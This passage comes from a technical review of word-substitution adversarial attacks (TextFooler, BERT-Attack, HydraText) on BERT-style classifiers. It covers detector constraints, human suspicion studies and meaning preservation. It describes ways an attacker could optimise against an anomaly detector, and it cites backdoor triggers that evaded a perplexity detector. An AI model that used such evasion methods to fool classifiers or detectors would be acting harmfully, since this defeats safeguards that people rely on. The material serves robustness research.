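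A defence experiment in the Shanghai papers provides further evidence that the search matters. Wang and colleagues put the detector in front of BERT. Text that passed went straight to BERT, while for flagged text the system made three altered versions, for example by translating it into another language and back, and averaged BERT's predictions on them. Any text that passes the detector and fools BERT should also fool this system. TextFooler succeeded on 40.4% of IMDB reviews under the constraint, so it should have done at least as well here. Yet the system's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.3%, which makes the attack's success rate 2.4%.

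The BERT model in this system had extra training on altered texts, which may account for part of the gap. But when Wang and colleagues tested a similar defence with and without such training in the journal paper, the training raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler only from 74.5% to 77.2%. They point instead to the random changes made to the text, which distort the scores that the attack uses to rank words. If this is the main cause, many IMDB reviews have undetected versions that fool BERT, but TextFooler fails to find them because its scores are unreliable.

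### Ordinary texts that the detector rejects

A detector that flagged everything would reduce every attack's success rate to zero, and BERT would appear perfectly robust. The real detectors have a milder form of this problem. If a detector already gives an unaltered review a score near 1, it will probably also give high scores to versions with one or two words changed. The attack then fails on that review, however easily BERT could be fooled on it.

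False positives could explain more than a third of the fall in success rate on SST-2, but very little of it on MR. On SST-2, the detector for TextFooler flags 18.9% of untouched reviews. Suppose that TextFooler can't produce an undetected version of any of these, and that without the constraint it would fool BERT on 61.0% of them, as it does overall. False positives would then lower the success rate by 0.189 × 61.0 = 11.5 percentage points, out of a total fall of 29.6. On MR, the same assumptions give 3.1 points out of 45.3. The true figures are probably lower, because an attack can sometimes turn a flagged review into one that passes.

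The general detector in the journal paper provides a rough check. Its precision and recall against TextFooler on SST-2 imply a false positive rate of about 8.8%, less than half the earlier figure, and the constrained success rate was indeed higher, at 35.9% instead of 31.4%. But the success rate rose by about as much on MR, where the false positive rate hardly changed, so some other difference between the detectors must also affect the success rate.

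A flag alone also doesn't show whether the classifier would have made a mistake. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) exploits this by altering a text so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly.

The detector may also explain why TextFooler's constrained success rates against BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are so close. The three models could be equally good on natural reviews, but the rates would also be close if the detector blocked the same kinds of text regardless of the classifier.

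### Why the threshold is a switch

To justify the threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues plotted the general detector's scores for 500 adversarial and 500 untouched texts. The scores lay either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, so moving the threshold to 0.2 or 0.8 would change almost no decisions. A website can't fix a high false positive rate by raising the threshold to 0.8, and a researcher can't require slightly more natural text by lowering it to 0.3.

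Extreme scores don't mean that the detector is reliable. The general detector missed 18.2% of TextFooler's MR examples, and since hardly any texts score in the middle, most of the missed ones must have scored below 0.1.

Finer adjustment may still be possible near the ends of the scale. With two classes, the anomaly score depends only on the difference $z$ between the model's raw scores for "tampered with" and "untouched":

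$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are close together, but they correspond to $z$ values of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. A threshold on $z$ could separate texts that fall on the same side of a score threshold of 0.5 or 0.8.

The plot also appears to cover the output of ordinary attacks, and a search run under the constraint may produce texts with different scores. Ordinary attacks often stop when the victim model only slightly favors the wrong label. Similarly, a search that accepts any score below 0.5 could stop at texts scoring 0.4 or 0.45, and the exact threshold would matter a great deal for those texts.

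### A lower bound on what an attacker could do

In these experiments, the detector only vetoes texts. TextFooler still chooses substitutes for their effect on BERT, even if they are also the most likely to trigger the detector. An attacker who could query the detector might weigh the two at every step, for example by choosing the substitute that gives the lowest value of

$$F_Y(X') + \lambda\,\mathrm{Score}(X')$$

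where $F_Y(X')$ is the victim's score for the correct label and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evasion gets. Because neither TextFooler nor BERT-Attack does anything like this, their constrained success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the same detector under the same limits. TextFooler's 35.2% on MR shows that at least that share of reviews has an undetected version that fools BERT. It doesn't show that the other 64.8% have none.

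The true figure could be much higher, because an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the possible substitutions. Yoo and colleagues point out that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about $10^{34}$. Most of these would break the other limits, but TextFooler submitted an average of only 166 queries per MR review in Jin and colleagues' tests.

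Researchers have already encountered this problem with image classifiers. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues describe it as best practice to test detectors against attackers who actively try to avoid detection. They add that such attacks are hard to design, and that recent work suggests most detectors have been incompletely evaluated as a result.

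The bound applies only to evasion. Some of the texts that evade the detector may read badly or have lost the original meaning, so the share of reviews with a natural, faithful version that BERT misclassifies could be lower than 35.2%.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would give TextFooler and BERT-Attack the same query budget, counting queries to both the classifier and the detector. Without a detector, TextFooler used more than twice as many queries as BERT-Attack on IMDB. If BERT-Attack's success rate under the detector constraint rose sharply when it could make as many queries as TextFooler, its low success rate would be the result of stopping early. Removing the limit on the share of words BERT-Attack may replace would test the same explanation.

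Researchers could also run beam search and particle swarm under the anomaly-score constraint. If both levelled off near TextFooler's 35% success rate on MR, there would probably be few undetected versions that fool BERT, which would support Wang and colleagues. If both reached 60%, the drop in TextFooler's success rate would mostly reflect a weak search.

Researchers could test how the detector's strictness affects the result by varying its threshold and rerunning the attack each time. Morris did this for sentence similarity, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on most datasets. For the anomaly score, even steps in $z$ would be more useful, with each threshold labelled by its false positive rate. A large drop in success at a false positive rate of 1% could not be explained by the detector rejecting ordinary reviews, but that explanation would be hard to rule out if the drop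 appeared only at 10% or 20%.

None of these experiments measures BERT's robustness directly, because each depends on an attack. A more direct test would be to replace a few words at random in many reviews, then compare BERT's error rates on the reviews the detector flags and the ones it doesn't. If BERT copes well with natural text, it should make clearly fewer mistakes on unflagged reviews than on flagged ones with the same number of changed words. Similar error rates would mean that the detector had removed many of BERT's mistakes from the count without identifying the kind of text that causes them.

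## Whether human readers notice constrained attacks less

The researchers who designed word-substitution attacks collected little evidence on whether readers notice the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues used two human judges for TextFooler and that Li and colleagues used three for BERT-Attack. Neither team asked its judges whether a text looked computer-altered.

Later studies asked far more readers that question, but almost always about attacks run without a detector. They show how suspicious ordinary attacks look and what makes them noticeable. In one small experiment, Tonni and colleagues also constrained an attack and asked readers to compare the results.

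### How often readers suspect a change

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Each participant first read ten texts of up to 50 words, one at a time. Five were originals and five were altered versions of other reviews, so nobody saw two versions of the same text. Participants chose a sentiment for each text, rated how clear its meaning was, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

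Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. The table shows the share of texts that participants labeled correctly for each attack.

| Version | Judged computer-altered (%) | Labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 88.8 |
| FGA | 46.5 | 84.2 |
| BAE | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| CLARE | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| IGA | 59.1 | 87.5 |
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 85.9 |
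| BERT-Attack | 63.9 | 71.1 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9 | 86.8 |
| PWWS | 65.5 | 74.8 |
| PSO | 68.5 | 63.5 |

FGA is a faster version of the Alzantot attack. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their substitutes from a fill-in-the-blank model. BAE and CLARE are among the three least suspicious attacks, but participants labelled the texts these two altered correctly only slightly more than half the time. Some of these texts may have looked normal because they now expressed a different opinion. Across all nine attacks, participants labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly.

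The sample contained many heavily altered texts because Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to cover every level of alteration up to 40% of the words. In 63% of the judgements on TextFooler, the attack had changed more than a quarter of the words, whereas Jin and colleagues reported an average of 16.7% on MR. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changes, so the survey may overstate how suspicious TextFooler's usual output looks. The overstatement may be small, though, because with equal numbers of originals and TextFooler texts, participants would be right about 70% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler on MR.

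### What gives an altered text away

When participants judged a text to be computer-altered, they also marked the words they thought had changed. They found 45.28% of the changed words in those texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people can detect almost half of the changes in adversarial text, but this figure leaves out the altered texts that participants took for human writing. If the omitted texts contained a similar number of changes each, participants found about 27% of all changed words.

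In the second part of the survey, participants saw four more altered texts and knew how many words had changed in each. They found 52.38% of the changed words. Random guessing would have found only about 20–25%, because that was the average share of words changed in these texts.

Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The latter rate is close to the 21.43% for original texts, which suggests that an attack could escape notice if its output were easy to understand.

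The survey's result on grammar is surprising and may be a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected 73.0% of the altered texts in which they saw no grammar errors and only 44.6% of those in which they saw some. They conclude that grammar errors do not make a text look unnatural. But they asked participants whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the researchers counted each "yes" as a report of an error, the two percentages are swapped.

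A mix-up would also explain why CLARE's texts apparently had the most errors of any attack when participants read them alone (53.8%), but the fewest new errors when participants compared them with the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack showed the opposite pattern, with 23.7% and 55.4%. Whether there was a mix-up matters because a detector that rejects ungrammatical text would help an attack escape notice only if bad grammar makes readers suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues published the participants' answers, so other researchers could check.

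### When people choose the substitutes

If altered texts look odd because automatic attacks choose words badly, people should be able to choose better ones. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, with 43 crowd workers and 170 IMDB reviews. The workers replaced individual words, trying to change a RoBERTa classifier's label while preserving the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction and showed how each replacement affected the classifier's confidence.

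The workers succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler. Other people rated how natural each review was, from 1 to 5. The next table shows how much lower the attacked reviews were rated, on average, than the originals, counting only successful attacks that kept the review's sentiment.

| Who or what chose the words | Fall in naturalness |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.67 |
| Crowd workers | 0.50 |
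| BAE | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 0.17 |
| Alzantot (faster version) | −0.16 |

The crowd workers' texts were not significantly more or less natural than those of any automatic attack. The study was too small to show that they were equally natural, because its margin of error allowed for a moderate difference between the workers and TextFooler in either direction. The workers preserved the sentiment in only 58% of their successful attacks, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

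These results suggest that the task itself is part of the problem. Someone who may only swap single words, and must keep going until a classifier makes a mistake, may have few good options. If every version of a review that fools the classifier reads badly, using a detector to reject bad versions cannot help.

Raters gave a naturalness score of 4.5 to a review that called a film one of the "dullest" the reviewer had seen. A worker's version, with "simplest" in place of "dullest" and "amazes the mind" in place of "boggles the mind", scored 4.3. TextFooler's version, with "neatest", scored 4.0. BAE's version scored 3.7 even though it contained "liest", which isn't a word in this sense. The raters judged how natural a review was, not whether a computer had altered it, and they may have forgiven mistakes because online reviews are often careless.

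### Suspicion as a matter of degree

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had crowd workers rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had replaced some of the words. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale separates slight doubt from firm belief. On IMDB, the average was 2.59 for original reviews and 3.14 for altered ones, although the attack had changed only about 3% of the words. On news items, where it changed about 15%, the averages were 2.18 and 3.16.

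Meng and Wattenhofer conclude that people find their examples hard to recognise. Scores near the middle of the scale suggest uncertainty, but readers were clearly more suspicious of the altered texts. Such ratings are also imprecise. The workers rated the similarity between IMDB reviews and identical copies at only 4.13 out of 5.

Tonni and colleagues carried out a much larger study on MR. They used 603 reviews, each in its original form and as altered by four attacks. Crowd workers read the sentences one at a time and never saw two versions of the same one. They knew that a computer had altered some of the sentences, but not how many. They gave each a suspicion score:

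1. Very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it
2. Probably human and unaltered
3. Uncertain
4. Probably altered by a computer
5. Very confident that a computer altered it

| Version | Mean suspicion | Scored 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17 |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21 |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35 |

Every average rating is on the human side of "uncertain". The differences between the originals and the output of TextFooler and Alzantot fell just short of statistical significance (p-values between 0.06 and 0.07). These readers suspected TextFooler's reviews hardly more often than real ones, while the participants in the 2023 survey suspected about three times as many.

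Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two studies agree if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, but the results are then close only for the altered sentences. By that rule, readers suspected 71% of the altered sentences and 61% of the originals, compared with 60.33% and 21.43% in the survey. The difference may come partly from the heavily altered texts in the survey and partly from its yes-or-no question, which forced unsure participants to choose.

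Readers' expectations had little effect on the scores. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of readers that most of the sentences were altered, the average score for all sentences rose only from 2.35 to 2.60, and the attacks stayed in the same order. The two studies also differ on whether BAE or TextFooler is more suspicious, and Tonni and colleagues do not know why.

The Pruthi attack misspells words, and readers found its output significantly more suspicious than the originals. This weakens the idea that readers attribute misspellings to human carelessness. But the attack could alter up to half the words in a sentence, so readers may still forgive a single typo. The instructions also mentioned changes to characters, which may have made readers more wary of misspellings.

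### How far readers agree

To measure disagreement, Tonni and colleagues collected three scores for each of 315 sentences. For each sentence $i$, they calculated the average distance between the individual scores $k_{ic}$ and the middle score $\tilde{k}_i$:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \left| k_{ic} - \tilde{k}_i \right|$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 5 give $(1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.33$, the highest possible value, and three identical scores give 0. The average was 0.61, and all three readers agreed on only 43 of the 315 sentences.

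Tonni and colleagues describe this as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the greatest possible disagreement. Agreement looks weaker when compared with chance. If readers had picked scores at random, in the same proportions as in the study overall, the average would have been about 0.70, so one reader's suspicion of a sentence is a poor guide to another's.

Careless crowd workers are probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because three native-speaking colleagues who did not know the study's purpose disagreed to a similar degree (0.65). In the 2023 survey, participants with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers and 54.8% for those with limited proficiency.

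### Predicting suspicion with a model

The usual measures of similarity to the original barely correlate with readers' suspicion. Tonni and colleagues correlated suspicion scores with eleven such measures (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The strongest correlation was −0.138, and the correlation for BERTScore, one of the two measures that Morris tested as a constraint, was −0.094. This may be partly because the attacks had changed most sentences only slightly, so similarity varied little. The disagreement between readers would also weaken any correlation.

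Tonni and colleagues then trained a model to predict the suspicion scores directly. It averages two predictions:

- A BERT model reads the sentence. By itself, its predictions had a correlation of 0.396 with readers' scores.
- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses 322 numbers that describe the sentence. These include the share of words changed, results from two grammar checkers, measurements borrowed from existing attack detectors, and a score from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. By itself, it reached 0.456.

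Together they reached a correlation of 0.515, so the predictions account for about 27% of the variation in readers' scores. The correlation was lower for TextFooler's output alone (0.37) and lower still for BAE's (0.15). An attacker could use this predictor, but a website could not use it as it stands, because calculating the share of changed words requires the original text.

Readers' scores for unaltered sentences were particularly useful for training. A BERT model trained only on these scores reached a correlation of 0.30 across all the test sentences, while models trained on the output of a single attack reached between 0.15 and 0.22. Readers seem to react to odd writing in general, including when people wrote it.

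Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score how suspicious sentences were on the same five-point scale. From the spread of its scores, they concluded that it detects attacks better than it predicts suspicion. The prompt may have contributed to this result, since it described GPT-4 as an AI trained to detect altered sentences.

GPT-4 also made mistakes in both directions. It gave a 4 to a genuine review that predicted viewers would be "yawning with admiration" and a 1 to a TextFooler review that called a film a "frighteningly plaintive assembly of imagery". Even so, in three of four comparisons, models given the text and GPT-4's scores made better predictions than models given the text and measurements from an existing attack detector.

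### Constraining an attack by predicted suspicion

Tonni and colleagues used their predictor to constrain TextFooler. In addition to the attack's usual limits, each altered review had to have a predicted suspicion score below 2.5. They tested the constraint on a small set of reviews, chosen in three steps:

1. They found 61 reviews for which ordinary TextFooler's output had a predicted score above 2.5.
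2. The constrained attack produced a version with a lower predicted score for 42 of them.
3. They removed versions whose scores seemed implausibly low compared with the original's, which left 23.

The paper gives the result of the second step as "42 (80.3%)", but 42 out of 61 is 68.9%, so one of the numbers must be wrong. This does not affect the tests on the final 23. The rule for the third step is also unclear. Read literally, it keeps only versions that score 0.2 below the original, but of the paper's three examples, two score higher than the original and the third scores only 0.13 lower. The researchers probably meant to remove versions that scored more than 0.2 below the original.

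Five crowd workers then saw each constrained review next to ordinary TextFooler's version and chose the one that looked human-written. The majority chose the constrained version in 18 of the 23 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.0106). When workers scored the reviews separately, mean suspicion was 2.26 for the constrained versions and 2.61 for the ordinary ones.

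The three examples show how much the benefit varied:

| Original wording | TextFooler | Constrained TextFooler | Votes for constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial suspense" | "synthetic awaited" | "synthetic suspense" | 5 of 5 |
| "seems to pursue" | "seems to sues" | "seems to undertaken" | 3 of 5 |
| "action sequences boring" | "action sequences uninspiring" | "action sequences tedium" | 2 of 5 |

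In the first example, the constraint removed an obvious error. In the second, both versions are ungrammatical. In the third, the constraint replaced a good substitute with a bad one, because the predictor wrongly gave "tedium" a lower suspicion score than "uninspiring" or even the original "boring".

The experiment shows that a constraint trained on readers' judgements can make an attack less noticeable, at least for some texts. But the researchers had picked reviews on which they expected TextFooler to do badly, which left more room for improvement. The constrained versions were about as suspicious as TextFooler's output in general (2.24) and more suspicious than the average original (2.05).

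The third selection step may also have made the constraint look better than it is. An implausibly low score may mean the search exploited a mistake by the predictor. If the researchers removed such texts, they left out 19 of the 42 cases, possibly including those where the constraint had failed. They call the experiment small-scale and suggest that a better constraint could set a lower limit for each text based on the original's score.

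They also did not report how far the constraint reduced TextFooler's success rate across all reviews, or whether the constrained versions kept their meaning. The study covers only English film reviews and attacks that change words or characters. Tonni and colleagues would like to extend it to attacks that paraphrase whole sentences. They cite a human evaluation in which such paraphrases were less grammatical than sentences written by people, although paraphrases might be expected to look more human.

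### Detectors trained on attacks and detectors trained on readers

The Shanghai group's detector and the suspicion predictor can both act as a constraint on TextFooler, but they learned different things.

| | Shanghai group's detector | Suspicion predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Whether an attack altered the text | How suspicious readers found it |
| Odd sentence by a person | Labelled as normal | May have a high score |
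| Altered sentence that reads well | Labelled as tampered with | May have a low score |
| Performance on TextFooler's MR reviews | Flags 80.2%, and 3.8% of originals | Correlation of 0.37 with readers' scores |
| Test of constrained texts on readers | None known | Readers preferred 18 of 23 |

In their journal paper, Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as imperceptible only if people still label it correctly and cannot distinguish it from an original. By that definition, only readers can confirm that the constraint works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation applies the definition directly, but call it expensive and hard to replicate. Neither this paper nor their conference paper reports a test in which people judged the constrained texts. Other researchers do not appear to have published such a test for a detector trained on attack output. The judges of DA3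 rated grammar and meaning, but not how suspicious the texts seemed.

Existing figures suggest that the detector rejects many texts that readers would accept. It flags about 80 in 100 TextFooler reviews on MR, while readers in the study by Tonni and colleagues found only 21 in 100 suspicious (a score of 4 or 5). If the two sets of reviews are similar, at least 59 of the 80 flagged reviews would not have made those readers suspicious. If readers instead suspected 61.5%, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the minimum falls to about 19. Some of the drop in attack success under the constraint therefore comes from rejecting texts that many readers would not have noticed.

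Text that evades a machine detector can also be easy for human readers to spot. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger in the input. The triggers evaded a perplexity-based detector. When 34 people tried to identify which of five texts contained the trigger, their accuracy was below chance for some triggers but 97.1% for another. These triggers are not word substitutions, however, and perplexity is a cruder test than a trained detector.

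Researchers could start to test the Shanghai detector using the suspicion scores that Tonni and colleagues published and the code that Wang and colleagues released. They could run the detector on the 603 TextFooler reviews and check whether readers were less suspicious of the ones it misses. At the reported detection rate, it would miss about 119. Given how much readers' scores vary, those 119 would have to average about 0.25 points lower than the rest before the difference could be distinguished from chance. That is more than the 0.19-point average difference between TextFooler's reviews and the originals. BAE's reviews would make a better test, because their average is 0.63 points above the originals'.

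Even a clear result would apply only to texts that happened to pass the detector, not to texts that an attack found by searching for a way past it. To test the second kind, researchers would need to run TextFooler with and without the constraint on the same randomly chosen reviews. Readers could then score the originals and both altered versions, with each reader seeing at most one version of each review. The test should include every successful constrained text, even those with implausibly low anomaly scores.

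## What the constraint does to meaning

A text can pass the detector and look ordinary to readers, but no longer mean what the original meant. Wang and colleagues point out in their journal paper that putting "not" before "happy" turns a positive sentence into a negative one. But neither of their 2022 papers measures how well the constrained texts keep their meaning or their correct label. For the constrained attacks, both papers report only success rates.

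### A score computed from one text

Whether an attack preserves meaning depends on both the original text and the altered one, but the detector's anomaly score depends only on the altered text. Suppose an attack produces the sentence "The film is a chore to sit through". It would get the same score whether the original called the film a bore or a joy. The first change keeps the meaning and the second reverses it, so no threshold on the score can separate them. Training the detector better wouldn't help, because its input doesn't include the original.

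An invented example shows how this can distort a success rate. The classifier correctly labels the original review, "A gripping thriller from start to finish", as positive. The attack finds two substitutes for "gripping", and both change the label to negative.

| Substitute | Anomaly score | Label a reader would give | Classifier's new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clutching" | 0.95 | Positive | Negative, which is wrong |
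| "tedious" | 0.03 | Negative | Negative, which is correct |

"A clutching thriller" is clumsy, but most readers would guess that it is praise, so the classifier is wrong to label it negative. "A tedious thriller" is natural and hostile, and the classifier is right to label it negative. The constraint rejects the first text and accepts the second. The researchers would therefore record a successful attack even though the classifier labeled the accepted text correctly.

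Real attacks involve the same choice. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two altered versions of each of 199 short texts, judging separately which kept the meaning better and which sounded more authentic. To show that the two answers can differ, their instructions included an example in which replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock" but completely changes the meaning. Similarly, the paraphrase that Wang and colleagues scored at 0.4% no longer indicated whether the film was good.

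Under the constraint, preserving meaning still depends on the attack's other limits, which compare the altered text with the original. The tests with antonyms showed that those limits allow many changes of meaning.

### How the constraint could help or harm

The constraint can still affect fidelity indirectly, because garbled text often loses its meaning. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A detector that rejects such sentences removes some of the worst failures of meaning. But a substitution can also change the meaning and leave the text grammatical, as when TextFooler turned praise for a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling into criticism by replacing the phrase with "pompous enough".

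Whether fidelity rises or falls depends on which texts the detector rejects. Suppose an attack produces 100 successful texts, of which 60 keep their meaning, 30 are garbled, and 10 are fluent but have a different meaning. The detector rejects the 30 garbled texts and passes the 10 fluent ones with a different meaning. If it also passes 30 of the 60 faithful texts, the faithful share rises from 60% to 75%, but if it passes only 10 of them, the share falls to 50%. In the second case it passes 20% of all the texts, which is about the pass rate of the Shanghai group's detector on TextFooler's MR reviews. The group's papers don't report how many of those reviews kept their meaning.

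The attack can also try another word after a rejection, so the effect depends on what other words are available. Chiang and Lee sorted the top 30 candidates for each word from three sources. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Kind of candidate | Word vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
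| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

When BERT fills in a hidden word, its candidates include almost as many antonyms as synonyms in the right sense. Both fit the sentence, so a detector is unlikely to rate the synonym as much more natural. TextFooler uses the word vectors, which produced no antonyms in this test. The constraint is therefore more likely to favour substitutions that read fluently but reverse the meaning in attacks that take their candidates from BERT than in TextFooler.

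Taking synonyms from a dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. PWWS uses WordNet, but of the 26,600 PWWS substitutions in news items that Chiang and Lee examined, only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. For "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet lists "urge", which is a synonym of another sense of "recommend". The count is strict, since it also counts "advocate" as a wrong sense, though many readers would accept "I highly advocate it".

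The closest direct evidence comes from the BAE attack, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions. Yin and colleagues found that readers thought the sentiment had changed much more often in the reviews a detector missed than in those it caught. However, that detector relied on the victim classifier's behaviour. A classifier tends to be confident about a review whose sentiment really has changed, so such a detector is especially likely to miss it. The Shanghai group's detector might be better at catching these reviews.

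### Limits set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues used people's judgements to set the limits on meaning in their stricter version of TextFooler, which succeeded far less often than the original. They name four kinds of limit, on meaning, grammar, suspicion and character overlap with the original text. Replacing "summer's" with "5umm3r's" breaks the overlap limit even if readers still understand the line. An attacker need not meet all four. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, for example, needs good grammar but could change most of the characters.

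Morris and colleagues first tested whether existing attacks met their claimed limits. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful texts. The workers compared the original and altered versions and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic-algorithm attack 2.70. Individual ratings were rough, because on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer.

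Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if one word has reversed the meaning. This is a reason for caution about DA3's ratings, because its judges chose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar".

LanguageTool detected added grammar errors in an average of 38% of TextFooler's texts across five datasets, ranging from 20.1% on MNLI to 61.2% on Yelp, a set of business reviews. In the test of suspicion, the judges suspected 57.0% of the altered MR reviews and 18.6% of the originals, for an accuracy of 69.2%.

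Morris and colleagues arrived at their stricter limits in two steps:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they chose a minimum word similarity of 0.90.
2. With that limit in place, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts from each level. On average, people agreed that texts at 0.98 preserved the meaning, so they chose that level.

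They measured sentence similarity with a BERT model trained for that task and rejected any substitution that LanguageTool flagged as an error. The table compares TextFooler before and after the change. They did not collect ratings of meaning for the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Success rate against BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
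| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| SNLI | – | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | 95.1 → 14.8 |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the altered text has to keep its meaning and grammar. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a constraint that doesn't measure meaning.

The stricter limits also made the attack less noticeable, although Morris and colleagues used no detector of unnatural text. Judges' accuracy in telling altered MR reviews from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, perhaps partly because the attack changed fewer words (11.1% instead of 18.9%).

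Removing one constraint at a time raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9% for the word-similarity limit, 28.7% for the sentence-similarity limit, and only 11.6% for the grammar check. The two similarity limits therefore account for most of the fall in success. The grammar check's small effect doesn't mean that bad grammar was rare, because LanguageTool misses many errors.

TextFooler succeeds on 35.2% of MR reviews under the Shanghai group's constraint, more than three times its rate under these limits. Some of the additional successes may be texts that lost their meaning and still passed the detector. But limits this strict also exclude good substitutes, so the comparison can't show how many of the additional successes lost their meaning.

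Morris and colleagues also added the altered texts to BERT's training data with their original labels. From the MR training set, ordinary TextFooler produced 7,382 texts and the stricter version only 825. Adding the larger set lowered BERT's accuracy on normal reviews, while adding the smaller one raised it slightly. Wrong labels could explain this, since the classifier learns a mistake when a review's sentiment has changed but its label has not. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

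### Searching for the closest successful version

A fixed threshold treats a text that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, instead designed an attack that keeps looking for a closer version after it has fooled the classifier. Their attack, HydraText, tries to maximise three quantities:

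$$f_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label changes} \\ 1 - P(\text{correct label}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$f_2 = -(\text{number of words changed}), \qquad f_3 = \text{sentence similarity to the original}$$

One version beats another if it is at least as good on both $f_1$ and $f_2$ and better on one of them. If they tie on both, the more similar version wins. Suppose one version fools the classifier with two changes and another fools it with three. Both have an $f_1$ of 1, so the first wins on $f_2$. A version with one change that hasn't yet fooled the classifier neither beats nor loses to either of them, so the attack keeps it as a possible starting point for a better text.

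The search works as follows:

1. Start a collection that contains only the original text.
2. Pick a text from the collection at random and make three new versions. One replaces an additional word, one restores an original word, and one exchanges a substitute for a different one.
3. Add each new version unless a text in the collection beats it, and remove any texts that the new version beats or equals.
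4. Stop after 2,000 rounds, or after trying every one-word variation of the best text.

The collection never holds more than one successful text, because any two would tie on $f_1$ and the one with fewer changes, or the more similar one, would replace the other. HydraText also works when the classifier returns only a label. $f_1$ then favours more changes until the label flips, while $f_2$ favours fewer, so the attack keeps unsuccessful texts with different numbers of changes and tries random substitutions on them.

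Liu and colleagues compared attacks on texts of 10 to 100 words and counted any attack that changed more than 25% of the words as a failure. The table shows results against BERT. PSO is the particle swarm attack, and in these tests HydraText draws its substitute words from the same source as PSO does.

| Dataset | Attack | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
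| MR | TextFooler | 78.6 | 14.7 | 0.597 | 128 |
| MR | PSO | 84.6 | 11.2 | 0.615 | 502 |
| MR | HydraText | 86.1 | 10.8 | 0.702 | 272 |
| News | TextFooler | 57.5 | 12.9 | 0.647 | 338 |
| News | PSO | 66.4 | 13.6 | 0.605 | 5,126 |
| News | HydraText | 75.0 | 11.7 | 0.676 | 1,357 |

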